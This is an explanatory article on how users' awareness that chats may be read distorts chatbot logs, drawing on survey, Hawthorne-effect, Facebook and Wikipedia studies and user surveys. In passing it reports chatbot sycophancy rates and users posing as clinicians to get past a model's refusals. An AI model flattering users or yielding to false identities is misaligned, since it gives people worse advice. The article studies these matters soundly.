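# How awareness of being observed distorts the usage logs used to study AI behavior and harm

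## Conversation logs and how being watched can change them

A conversation log is a stored record of what a user typed to a chatbot and what the model answered, with details such as the time and the model version. AI companies keep these logs as part of running their services, and academic researchers have assembled smaller public collections. Both groups use logs to study how people and models behave, including how often users ask for help with a crime, how readily a model flatters its user, and whether people in distress turn to a chatbot. In doing so, they assume that people type roughly what they would if nobody else could see it.

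People can behave differently when they know or suspect that someone is watching, which is called the observer effect or Hawthorne effect. It overlaps with social desirability bias, the tendency to report or show what others approve of and hide what they disapprove of. Researchers have long studied both in surveys, web search and social media. Few studies have measured them directly in chatbot logs, so most claims about these logs rest on interviews, small experiments and reasoning from how researchers built each dataset. This section covers the behavior of human users; whether a model recognizes that someone is testing it is a separate subject.

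### What a log contains and who holds it

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the best-known public collection, *WildChat*, by giving visitors to a website free use of ChatGPT's models in exchange for permission to record and publish the chats. Each of the million conversations in the first release has a timestamped transcript, the user's country and state, some browser information and a hashed IP address, a scrambled network address that lets researchers link visits from one connection without learning the address itself. According to *RAW* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of similar size from a demonstration site for many models, has the text, the model's name, the language and moderation scores, but no timestamps or user identifiers. Researchers therefore can't use it to check whether users wrote differently after a news story about monitoring, or whether a particular person stopped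 raising a subject.

A hashed IP address identifies a person only roughly. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excluded 677,000 conversations from a later WildChat release, most of them probably from shared networks, and still treated its results about individual users with caution. It used WildChat because the Bing Copilot logs it also studied could not be released. Companies hold the most complete logs and rarely let outsiders see them.

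Some researchers ask users to export their own chat history and share it, a method called data donation. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), participants could install a browser extension that exported their chats from Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, and could black out passages before sharing the file. The 237 people who donated had used chatbots for longer, were more often single and disclosed more about themselves than those who did not. Such systematic differences between the people in a sample and those left out cause an error called selection bias, which the researchers adjusted for with a statistical model of who donates.

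The first of three relevant uses of logs is misuse detection, in which a company looks for people who break its rules or plan harm. ChatGPT's users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, far too many for staff to read, so companies use classifiers, which are programs, often language models, that sort conversations into categories. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a related tool at Anthropic that groups similar conversations and summarizes each group. The tool found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on one topic, spread over many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were acting together, and Anthropic removed them.

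Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured it in conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. From a sample of a million conversations, researchers selected about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier then checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged and kept its praise proportionate. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations and in 25% of those about relationships.

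User-welfare studies examine whether chatbot use helps or harms people, and how many users bring personal troubles to a chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) puts messages about relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of the total. Like the sycophancy rate, that figure is a prevalence, the share of conversations or users with a given property. An observer effect can distort a prevalence without anyone noticing. In misuse detection, it can also hide the one conversation that mattered, which is a different and possibly worse failure.

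### From a thought to a row in a dataset

Suppose an accountant has started drinking before work. He wonders whether a chatbot could help him stop, and whether his employer could fire him if it found out.

People who think they are being watched may censor themselves by leaving something out of a message, softening it, or sending nothing at all. Giving up a lawful activity for fear of being watched or punished is usually called a chilling effect. There are reasons for such fear. Reuters, quoted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026), reported that American lawyers were telling clients not to treat chatbots as confidants, after a federal judge ruled that a former chief executive could not keep his AI chats from prosecutors. Much smaller worries can also stop people from asking. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, surveyed 245 people in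 Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36. One interviewee wanted a fortune reading based on their birthdate, but thought about the other people on the account and did not ask. Logs don't record questions withheld in this way, but they also lack questions that people never thought of asking a chatbot or took to a doctor instead, which are missing for reasons unrelated to observation.

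A user who thinks his chat may be read may reword his question, ask about "a friend", and leave out his profession. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), researchers watched ten people complete tasks with a chatbot. Eight of them at first gave no sign of thinking about the sensitive details in their material. When the researchers added a panel that pointed out such details, all the participants began to anonymize what it flagged, except one who hardly used the chatbot. The study shows that attention to privacy can change wording, but with ten people and a tool designed to prompt caution, it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use. People also disguise themselves for reasons unrelated to being read. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of health questions in public chat datasets, reports that some users pose as clinicians so that the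 model will give medical advice more freely. Researchers can't tell from the log whether a false identity was meant to protect the user's privacy or to get past the model's refusals.

A user may also take the question to another account, service or model where it is less likely to be seen, which is called displacement. Several of the people whom Song and colleagues interviewed had opened separate free accounts for a few private conversations. Switching can also be innocent, since people change tools for price or quality. Wrongdoers may have practical reasons to switch too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that the groups the company tracks may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, so one company's log of such an operation would be incomplete even if nobody were hiding.

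If he does ask, he may delete the chat afterwards. This is concealment, as is using a mode that keeps no history. One of the Korean interviewees deleted everything so that others on the account would not form "unnecessary impressions". Other people delete chats to tidy a crowded sidebar. Chatterji and colleagues excluded all deleted conversations from their sample, whether people deleted them to hide them or to tidy up.

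Their other sampling rules excluded people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their messages, people who gave their age as under 18, users who were not logged in, accounts that OpenAI had banned or that were no longer active, and everyone on a business plan. None of these rules selects by topic, but they may still affect which topics appear in the sample. People who are nervous about who reads their chats are presumably more likely to opt out of training, and if so, the sample underrepresents them. Excluding banned accounts is unrelated to awareness of being observed, but it removes people whom the company banned for misuse. Tamkin and colleagues also dropped business customers, and in their general usage statistics they discarded any cluster that came from too few accounts, though they lifted that minimum when they used the tool for safety work.

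The last step, the classifier, can put a conversation in the wrong category. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors over the same user messages. One flagged 8.12% and the other 6.05%, but they agreed on only 3.73%. A manual check suggested that most of the messages flagged by only one detector were toxic, so each detector had missed many. At Anthropic, safety classifiers flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, while wrongly flagging job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Such errors occur whether or not users feel watched, but awareness of being watched can add to them, because the accountant's "friend" gives a classifier less evidence.

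To separate the losses caused by observation from other losses, researchers would have to know whether a conversation would be in the dataset, in the same words, if the user had been certain that nobody else could read it. They can rarely tell this from a log alone. At best, a log records that a chat was deleted or that an account opted out, and researchers have to find the reason another way, such as through an interview or an experiment.

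### Who might be reading

Users change their behavior in response to the reader they have in mind, who may never actually read the chat. The possible readers differ considerably from one another. There is some evidence about who can see what, but what users would hide from each reader is mostly inferred.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how automated systems scan what users write and do, and how trained staff review what the systems flag. The company may then ban the user, and it notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. A user who thinks only of the software has a reason to avoid words that might get the chat flagged, but can still pursue the subject. If the user imagines an employee reading the chat, they may drop the subject, as much from embarrassment as from fear of a ban.

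Observation by researchers is less intrusive. Chatterji and colleagues used classifiers to sort messages and read none themselves, and probably few users had that study in mind when they typed. WildChat's users, by contrast, had to accept a data-sharing agreement before they could type anything. *What's Up, Doc?* predicts that people will be more restrained under such conditions, which is a reasonable guess but not something the study measured. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in WildChat, raises the opposite possibility, that collecting data through a free service that needed no account drew people toward more sensitive or forbidden tasks.

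Courts and police can compel disclosure of chats, and a person can lose money or liberty because of what they learn. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), American authorities need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of chats, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. They can also ask the company to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90. The policy does not apply to parties in civil lawsuits, who go through the courts. Washington Post reporters, in an article reprinted as the Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*, found a dozen court cases over two years in which the public record cited chatbot transcripts. In many of them, the transcripts came from the user's own device. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT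 conversations* (2026), a California judge in December 2026 ordered the release of chats by the person behind a mass shooting in British Columbia, in lawsuits that victims, families and the provincial government had brought against OpenAI. A user who thinks a court might read their chats will hold back admissions and questions about what is legal, even if they have done nothing wrong and only want to know the answer.

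If the accountant uses a work account or a work computer, his employer might read his chats, so he has reason to keep quiet about illness, a job search or a complaint about his manager, though probably not about spreadsheets. At home, other subjects are sensitive. The people Song and colleagues interviewed shared accounts with partners, siblings, parents and colleagues, and they held back personal worries and small revealing details that would not interest the police. According to OpenAI, parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's cannot read the chats but may get an alert if the system and its reviewers see signs of acute distress. A teenager who knows this has a reason to hide distress but not other subjects.

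Chats become public when users post links to them. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 such conversations from five services in *ShareChat*. They argue that people who know in advance that researchers are recording them behave in more socially approved ways, and that chats shared only afterwards avoid this problem. The argument is somewhat persuasive about what users type, but less so about what they share, because they choose which conversations others can see. An audience effect is a change in what people write that depends on who they think will read it. It can lead people to write to impress as well as to hold back. One Korean interviewee polished the wording of English-practice requests so that his or her English would look better to others using the same account.

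None of this shows that users normally suppress what they would otherwise say. *Disclose with Care* (2026), an experiment in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people on a sensitive topic, found that oversharing was common and that people gave away less identifying information once they could edit their transcripts with AI help. Many users may not think about anyone reading their conversations until something reminds them.

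### What missing conversations do to a measured prevalence

The effect of missing conversations on a prevalence takes one line of algebra. Let p be the true prevalence of sensitive conversations, counted among all the conversations people would have if nobody were watching, including those they now never start. Let a be the probability that a sensitive conversation reaches the sample, and b the probability that an ordinary one does. Then

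observed prevalence = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The observed share of sensitive conversations is the number of them that reach the sample divided by the number of all conversations that reach it. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of conversations are sensitive (p = 1%), and that half of the sensitive ones (a = 0.5) and 90% of the ordinary ones (b = 0.9) reach the sample. Out of 100,000 conversations, 1,000 are sensitive, and 500 of those reach the sample, along with 89,100 of the 99,000 ordinary ones. The researcher sees 500 sensitive conversations in 89,600, or about 0.56%, a little over half the true share.

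If a and b are equal, they cancel and the observed prevalence is exactly p. A dataset that has lost half of its conversations evenly still gives 1%, although a count of cases would be half what it should be. Only the ratio of a to b affects the observed prevalence, so even a small loss can bias it if the loss is uneven. When sensitive conversations are rare, the observed prevalence is close to p multiplied by that ratio. The ratio can also exceed one, as it would if WildChat did attract people with something to hide. With the two values swapped (a = 0.9, b = 0.5), the same true 1% would appear as about 1.8%.

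Both probabilities include every loss along the accountant's path, whatever its cause. If sampling rules and other causes remove 10% of sensitive and other conversations alike, awareness would have to remove 44% of the remaining sensitive ones to bring a down to the example's 0.5. The same error can affect comparisons over time. If a company announces new monitoring and a drops from 0.9 to 0.5 while p and b stay the same, the measured prevalence falls from 1% to 0.56%, and on a chart the monitoring would appear to have reduced misuse.

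The formula accounts for missing conversations but not for those worded to hide their sensitive content. If the classifier labels 200 of the 500 sensitive conversations in the sample as ordinary because of their careful wording, the measured prevalence drops again, to 0.33%, with a and b unchanged. Classifier errors in the other direction can outweigh both effects. Wrongly flagging 1% of the ordinary conversations adds 891 false cases and raises the measured prevalence to 1.3%, above the true value. Such errors can be bounded, but only with information from outside the log. With sycophancy, the problem starts before classification, because the classifier compares the model's answer with the user's account of events. If the accountant describes a quarrel with his wife and leaves out that he was drunk, a sympathetic reply may look proportionate, and nothing in the transcript would suggest otherwise.

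## What studies of surveys, search and social media found

To use the formula for measured prevalence, a researcher needs a rough estimate of how many sensitive conversations people hold back. Most expectations about this come from older studies of survey answers, factory output, Wikipedia reading and Facebook posts. Some of these studies compared what people said with a record of the truth, or what they did with their own behavior before anyone was watching. The results vary widely in size and sometimes in direction.

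### Answers to sensitive questions

Survey researchers can sometimes check answers against known facts. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) recount that people in the earliest American election studies overreported voting by 10 to 15 percentage points. They also cite a meta-analysis in which 30–70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. Both kinds of misreporting make the respondent look better.

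The drug figure comes from *Sensitive questions in surveys* (Tourangeau and Yan, 2007), a review of research on reporting errors about topics such as illegal drugs, abortion and sexual behavior. The review concludes that misreporting is common and depends largely on the situation, including whether people have anything embarrassing to report and how the survey is designed. People edit their answers to avoid embarrassment in front of an interviewer, or trouble if someone else learns what they said. Because misreporting depends more on the situation than on a habit of dishonesty, researchers can reduce it by changing how they ask. Some use randomized response or list experiments, in which no single answer reveals what a person did, but the simplest change is to remove the interviewer.

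Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008), in *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated voice system or a web form, and compared their answers with university records. Graduates who used the web form made the most sensitive admissions and gave the most accurate answers. Those who spoke to an interviewer made the fewest admissions, and those who used the automated voice system fell in between.

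The records matter because most earlier comparisons had no such check. If a web form collects more admissions than a phone call, people may be franker on the web, or people with something to admit may be more willing to fill in a web form. Researchers can't tell these two explanations apart without records. Anyone who finds more confessions in one chatbot dataset than in another has the same problem, and usually has no records to settle it.

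A web form also differs from a phone call in ways other than having no listener. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, isolated the effect of the listener. They recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health-screening interview with an animated character on a screen, which asked questions such as how well they slept and what they were most proud of. The experimenters told some participants that a computer program ran the character, and told the others that a person in another room was controlling it and could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person actually controlled the character in some sessions and it ran on its own in the rest.

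Afterwards the participants filled in questionnaires. Those who believed a computer was operating the character reported less fear of being judged by the interviewer, averaging 16.5 against 18.6 for the other participants. They also scored lower on impression management, the effort to look good to others, at 56.3 against 59.8. The paper gives the difference in fear as 0.75 standard deviations, but its own means and test statistic imply about 0.38, close to the 0.37 it gives for impression management. Both effects are modest. Who actually operated the character made no difference to either score.

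The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the researchers excluded everyone who did not believe what they had been told, along with sessions in which the operator learned what the participant believed or the software failed, which left 145 people. Excluding the disbelievers removes some of the protection of random assignment, since skeptical people may differ from trusting ones. Second, the questionnaires measured how people felt and presented themselves, not what they revealed. However, USC Today reported that participants were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing the conversation. One participant who had heard about the people next door complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

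Both groups knew that they were in a study, and the experimenters told the computer group that the system took in sound and video. The experiment therefore compared having a live listener with having none, and it had no group whose words nobody would keep. Other work suggests that a live listener matters on its own. Gratch and colleagues describe a survey technique in which people write their answer on a separate sheet and seal it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way than when they tell the interviewer, even though they know that someone will open the envelope later. Gratch and colleagues also cite an older meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler, which found that people disclose more to computers than in traditional assessments, especially about things that are illegal, unethical or stigmatized. Weisband and Kiesler attributed this to an illusion of privacy, as if people's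 answers disappeared into the computer.

### The Hawthorne effect

The observer effect is also called the Hawthorne effect, after the Western Electric Company's Hawthorne plant, a telephone-equipment factory outside Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers there varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils, to find out whether better light raised output. In the usual story, output rose after every change, even when the lights got dimmer, because the women were responding to the attention. People still repeat this story, as Saha (2025) does in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, an article about chatbots.

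Scholars thought the lighting data were lost until Levitt and List (2009), in *Was there Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. The data do not show the famous pattern. The engineers made all their lighting changes on Mondays, and output rose sharply on those days, but it rose similarly on Mondays without a change because the workers produced very little on Saturdays. During the first winter, output in all three rooms climbed to about 10% above its starting level, then fell back when the experiment paused for the summer. The next year the engineers changed the lights in only one room, yet output again rose in all three and dropped when summer came, so the summer drop was probably seasonal rather than a sign of a Hawthorne effect.

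Levitt and List found weak evidence of an effect of observation. Output was 3–4% higher while experiments were under way than before they began, although the difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room, month and year. Output also responded slightly more to artificial light, which the women knew the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light moved output by less than 1%. According to a later historical review quoted by Ergoweb, no one, including Levitt and List, has comprehensively analyzed all three of the original lighting experiments. The plant ran further experiments until 1932, changing rest periods and working hours, but managers changed other things at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the results to observation.

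Better evidence comes from studies designed to measure the effect. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 such studies, all but one in the health sciences, and 12 of them gave statistically significant evidence of some effect. Pooling the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.17 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30), where 1 would mean no difference. At that ratio, if half of an unobserved group did something, about 54% of the observed group would do it. The five randomized trials in the pool gave a ratio of only 1.06, with an interval that included 1.

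The effects varied widely around the average. Staff in intensive care units used antiseptic hand rub on 29% of the occasions that called for it during covert observation, and on 45% after researchers announced that they would be watching. Pediatricians prescribed antibiotics inappropriately in 46% of viral cases when nobody was recording, but in 17% when researchers taped the consultation. Among Swedes interviewed before an election, 95% voted, compared with 93% of those interviewed afterwards. Taking part in a study of breastfeeding had no detectable effect on when mothers stopped. Being watched may have affected hand cleaning more because staff know they are supposed to do it and it takes only seconds, whereas breastfeeding is harder to change.

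These studies also differ in what they count as being observed. In one trial, 11 of 123 men who filled in an online questionnaire about prostate cancer testing later took the test, compared with 2 of 126 who did not fill it in. The men may have been trying to please the researchers, but the questions may also have made them think about the test for the first time. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that there is no single Hawthorne effect and proposed the broader term "research participation effects."

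Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, break the effect into four biases. People who volunteer for a study differ from those who refuse. Once they have signed a consent form, they feel committed to its rules. They also try to do what they think the researchers want, and repeated measurement draws their attention to the subject. Only some of this is a reaction to being watched. The first bias is selection bias, which would exist even if nobody changed their behavior. A chatbot study that recruits participants, surveys them and then reads their logs could have all four biases. A company that samples its existing logs avoids most of them, but its users may still know about the monitoring.

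Berkhout and colleagues also found that the effect was smaller in better studies. Across 15 studies of outpatients, primary care and healthy people, the pooled odds ratio was 1.41. It was 1.04 in the eight studies with better evidence, with a confidence interval that included 1, and 1.79 in the seven with weaker evidence. This difference is a good reason to distrust large reported effects, though the analysis did not include hospital studies of hand hygiene, where a visible observer seems to make the most difference.

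A chatbot log is more like a video camera than a human observer taking notes. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled nine studies in which researchers filmed people and asked them about it afterwards. About 15% said they had changed their behavior because of the camera (confidence interval 8–23%). In a partly different set of studies, only 48% had noticed the camera. Several studies reported that people grew more comfortable and reacted less as filming continued. Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, so the 15% would not include people who changed their behavior without realizing it.

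### Posts, page views and searches

*Self-Censorship on Facebook* (Das and Kramer, 2013) used Facebook's website to record self-censorship as it happened among 3.9 million users over 17 days in July 2012. It counted each time someone typed at least five characters into a post or comment box and published nothing within the next ten minutes. Facebook recorded that text had been entered, but not the text itself. During the study, 71% of users left at least one post or comment unpublished. Users abandoned 33% of posts and 13% of comments.

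Das and Kramer thought that users abandoned posts mainly because of the audience, and some of their results fit that explanation. Users abandoned 34% of their status updates, which go to a loosely defined audience of acquaintances, but only 25% of posts on a particular friend's page. But they also abandoned 38% of posts to groups, whose membership is fairly well defined. Users with more politically varied friends held back fewer posts, although Das and Kramer had expected them to hold back more.

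A post counted as abandoned was also not necessarily self-censored. The writer may have been interrupted, decided the post was dull or published it later. In a diary study that Das and Kramer cite, 18 Facebook users said they held back posts to avoid arguments, offending or boring people, or contradicting the image they presented, but sometimes just because the app was inconvenient. The count of abandoned posts also misses everything that people decided against before they started typing, so it is neither a maximum nor a minimum for self-censorship. It does show how much writing never reaches a log of published posts. A chatbot log that begins when the user presses "send" also misses unsent writing.

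Other researchers have looked for chilling effects after a single piece of news. In June 2013, newspapers began reporting on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, which revealed that the National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined whether people then stopped reading Wikipedia articles that might look suspicious. According to The Washington Times (2016), the study used 48 articles on terrorism-related topics, including "car bomb," "jihad" and "Taliban." Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that Penney chose the topics from a US Department of Homeland Security keyword list and followed the traffic over 32 months.

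Penney's main method was an interrupted time series, explained in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017). He fitted one straight line to the monthly views before June 2013 and another to those after it. The gap between the lines at June 2013 is the immediate effect, and a difference in their slopes is a change in the longer trend. The immediate effect was a drop of more than 30%. The Intercept (2016) reports a 20% drop, perhaps from a simpler comparison of average views before and after. Citizen Lab's summary, *Chilling Effects* (2016), reports that traffic fell further for the topics that survey respondents had rated as especially privacy-sensitive. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker also reported a decline around the same date in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

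Other events can distort a before-and-after comparison. Months of news about surveillance may have drawn people's attention away from terrorism without frightening them. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably also drew readers to articles about terrorism just before the leaks. A burst of interest late in the first period tilts its trend line upward, which makes a return to normal look like a sudden drop.

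Penney partly addressed this by running the same analysis on Wikipedia's overall traffic, which tests whether readers were leaving the site but not whether they had become less curious about terrorism. The larger fall for sensitive topics is better evidence of fear, because people whose attention had moved on would have no obvious reason to avoid the most compromising articles in particular, unless those articles were also the ones most in the news before June. Even if fear did cause the drop, page counts don't show whether the missing readers gave up on the subject or read about it somewhere they thought safer.

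Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, followed the same people before and after they knew researchers were watching. The participants, American office workers, joined a larger study in 2018 and gave the researchers access to their Facebook accounts. The accounts held an average of 82 months of posts from before each person joined and about five months from after. Individual posting is too irregular to forecast well, so the researchers first sorted people into five groups by personality, cognitive ability and well-being. They then used a standard method that extends past trends and seasonal patterns to forecast what the 316 people with enough data would have posted had they never joined. They counted any difference between the forecast and the actual posts as the observer effect.

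The groups reacted differently. Two posted 44% and 26% less than expected in the first two weeks, then drifted back toward normal. Two others posted an average of 17% and 24% more than expected over the first 100 days. Most people used fewer first-person pronouns, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that participants were sharing less about themselves. One group wrote less about work, which makes sense when researchers recruit people through their employers. In his later article about chatbots, Saha mentions the people who posted less but not those who posted more.

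This study had no comparison group. To check that their method did not produce spurious changes, Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis with 150 random dates from before people joined. One group showed a significant change on two of those dates, another on one, and the rest on none. This supports the forecasts, but dates from earlier years can't reveal the effect of an event in 2018 that reached everyone. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, about a firm that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent, broke in March of that year, in the middle of enrollment. It could have changed how people posted whether or not they were in a study. People joined between January and July, so the scandal came at different points in their participation, but it could still have affected the results. Participants also wore sensors, answered questionnaires and could earn up to $750,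 so the changes may be effects of taking part in general.

The psychological explanations are weaker than the basic finding. Saha and colleagues use the same tendency, to monitor oneself, to explain why two groups posted more and another posted less. If a trait can explain both results after the fact, it will not help anyone predict which users will post less.

Some studies find no reaction to being observed. In *How we browse* (2021), participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. The researchers expected any reaction to fade as people got used to the extension, but activity in the first week did not differ significantly from the second, and only 2 of 31 said they had altered their behavior. The researchers had no record from before the installation, so comparing the two weeks would miss anyone who began avoiding certain sites on the first day and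 kept it up. Someone who replaced embarrassing pages with respectable ones could also have spent just as long online.

### What carries over to chatbots

None of these figures can go straight into the formula. The share of drug users who underreported their use (30–70%) can't stand in for the share of sensitive conversations missing from chatbot logs, because chatbot users have a reason for candor that survey respondents don't. People who understate their drug use in a survey lose nothing by it, while the accountant who hides his drinking from a chatbot gets worse advice. Survey researchers also know whom they asked, so they can count refusals and sometimes check the answers. Researchers can't do either with a chatbot log.

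The direction of the effect is uncertain too. People mostly hide things when answering sensitive survey questions, but some of the Facebook users posted more when researchers were watching. If some chatbot users write less and others write more, the total can stay the same while the mix of people and topics changes. Steady traffic after a company announces new monitoring therefore doesn't show that nobody reacted.

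Reactions also seem to fade when nothing reminds people of the observer, as with the cameras and two of the Facebook groups. Most chatbot users have no researcher or consent form to remind them, so the effect may be small in ordinary use. It is more likely to show up after a well-publicized court ruling or a leak. Researchers could then copy Penney's design if their log has dates and they also track similar topics that nobody has a reason to hide. Doing so would be harder than with Wikipedia because companies keep releasing new models and gaining new kinds of users, which changes what people ask about.

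The interview with the animated character is the closest comparison to a chatbot conversation. A chatbot also asks and answers without a visible person who might disapprove, and the experiments suggest that people will tell it things they would not tell a human interviewer. People may be even more candid with a chatbot than with an animated character. Gratch and colleagues cite a study in which people who talked to an animated character gave more socially desirable answers over time, while those who used a text-based system gave fewer.

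Saha warns that this candor depends on a feeling of privacy that could vanish once users believe that someone is recording or studying their chats. The sealed-envelope results are some evidence against this prediction, since people were franker even though someone would read their answers later. But those readers were researchers with no reason to punish them, whereas a chatbot's records can reach an employer, the police or a court. Tourangeau and Yan describe two motives for holding back: embarrassment in front of an interviewer and fear of what others may do with the answer. A chatbot removes most of the first but leaves the second. If that holds for chatbots, users who have an account to themselves should be fairly open about things that are merely embarrassing, such as a rash or a crush on a colleague, and more guarded about things that could make them lose a job, a custody case or their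 freedom. No study of chatbot logs has tested this directly.

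## What chatbot users know about who reads their chats

If most users assume that only a machine sees their chats, fear of an employer or a court reading them won't change what they type, and the logs may be close to what people would write in private. Researchers have mostly surveyed users about what they know and how they protect themselves, though a few have watched people use a chatbot.

### Who users think can read their chats

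For *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. They recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and left privacy out of the invitation to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about it. They described ten situations and asked whether participants had heard of each one, whether they thought it possible and how much it concerned them. Only 39.8% had heard of a company's staff reading users' chats and 46.4% had heard of the authorities using chats as evidence in a criminal investigation, but 75.8% had heard that companies train their models on chats.

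After reading the descriptions, 91.0% of respondents found it believable that staff could read chats, and 93.4% that the authorities could. Only about 25% were quite or very concerned about staff and 29% about the authorities, compared with 63% for hackers leaking chats online. People who agree that something is possible may not think about it while typing, but their agreement suggests that a single news story could easily persuade them that it happens.

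Awareness was lower in DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults. DuckDuckGo benefits if people find other chatbot services alarming, because it offers its own, Duck.ai, which it promotes as private and recommends at the end of its write-up. It reports that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and that only 25% knew that the government can subpoena chats. It also reports that 43% knew none of six facts about who can see chats and how companies store them. The sample included people who don't use AI, which may explain part of the gap with the British results, but about a third of self-described active users also knew none of the six facts.

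DuckDuckGo also reports that 58% of people are uncomfortable with companies training AI on their conversations. This figure does not show how many people have changed, or would change, what they write.

People can also doubt that their chats are private without knowing the details. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users how much they agreed that their chats would stay private, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). The average was 40, slightly toward disagreement, but answers varied widely.

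The same people then rated how appropriate it was for someone to obtain their ChatGPT conversations in 30 short scenarios. Tran and colleagues randomly varied who received the conversations (a hospital, an insurance company, a government agency and so on) and why. Neither made a detectable difference to the ratings. Ratings depended more on whether the company had asked for consent, made the chats anonymous and removed personal details, although each of these moved the average by only about one to four points out of 100. This is weak evidence against the idea that users hide different things from different readers, because people were rating a transfer of chats they had already written, and the list of recipients did not include an employer or a partner.

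### Project Lily

In September 2026, Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, using leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations, sometimes in full, and rate the chatbot's replies. The ratings are meant to improve ChatGPT, for instance by making it less sycophantic. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information before they see a prompt, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably had no idea people were reading their chats. This fits the British survey, in which three in five people had never heard of staff reading chats.

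According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the contractors can also see a summary of ChatGPT's memory of a user, which sometimes shows what the user has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. OpenAI removes personal details with a model called Privacy Filter, but warns in its documentation that the model can miss uncommon identifiers. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story came out.

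Anthropic confirmed that people review chats from users who have turned on a setting that allows it, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. A year earlier, Meta had told Fortune (2025) that contractors on some of its AI projects could see certain personal information.

Both articles about Project Lily appeared on September 14, the day the story broke, so it was too early to measure whether people then used ChatGPT differently. Someone with access to dated logs could look for a change, as Penney did with Wikipedia. The effect might well be smaller than that of a court ruling, because a contractor who doesn't know a user's name can't do much to them. Users could also have responded by turning off model training. Their chats would then drop out of samples such as the one Chatterji and colleagues used, and the topics in the sample could shift even if nobody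 wrote differently.

### What users say they do

Few users report doing much to protect themselves. Malki and colleagues listed eight precautions, and the average participant had taken 1.4 of them. The most common were deleting chat history (31.3%) and removing sensitive information from prompts (27.0%). Only 7.1% had opted out of model training. Most participants did not know they could, and most of those who knew had not done it.

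In *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users recruited through social media and acquaintances. About 41% said they were likely to review or adjust their privacy settings after a conversation, compared with the 7% in the other survey who had opted out of training. The surveys covered different countries, and opting out is only one of several settings a person might adjust, but the gap is a reason not to treat what people say they will do as a measure of what they have done.

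Chatterji and colleagues left out people who had opted out, and the 7% figure can be used to estimate how much that matters. If 7% of users opt out, chat as much as everyone else, and raise a sensitive topic in 2% of their conversations, compared with 1% for other users, the true share is 1.07% and the sample shows 1%. Even if the topic made up 5% of their conversations, the true share would be only 1.28%. Unless many more people have opted out since the survey, or those who opt out are very unusual, this exclusion alone should not distort the results much.

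Rewording is harder to assess because its effect depends on what people remove. Some of the British participants replaced names and email addresses with placeholders. Others rephrased their questions in general terms or avoided using chatbots for anything sensitive. Placeholders hardly affect a count of topics, since a question about drinking is still about drinking, but the other two precautions can change it. Malki and colleagues did not measure how often people took each precaution. One participant who tried not to share personal information complained that "the responses I get back are too generic."

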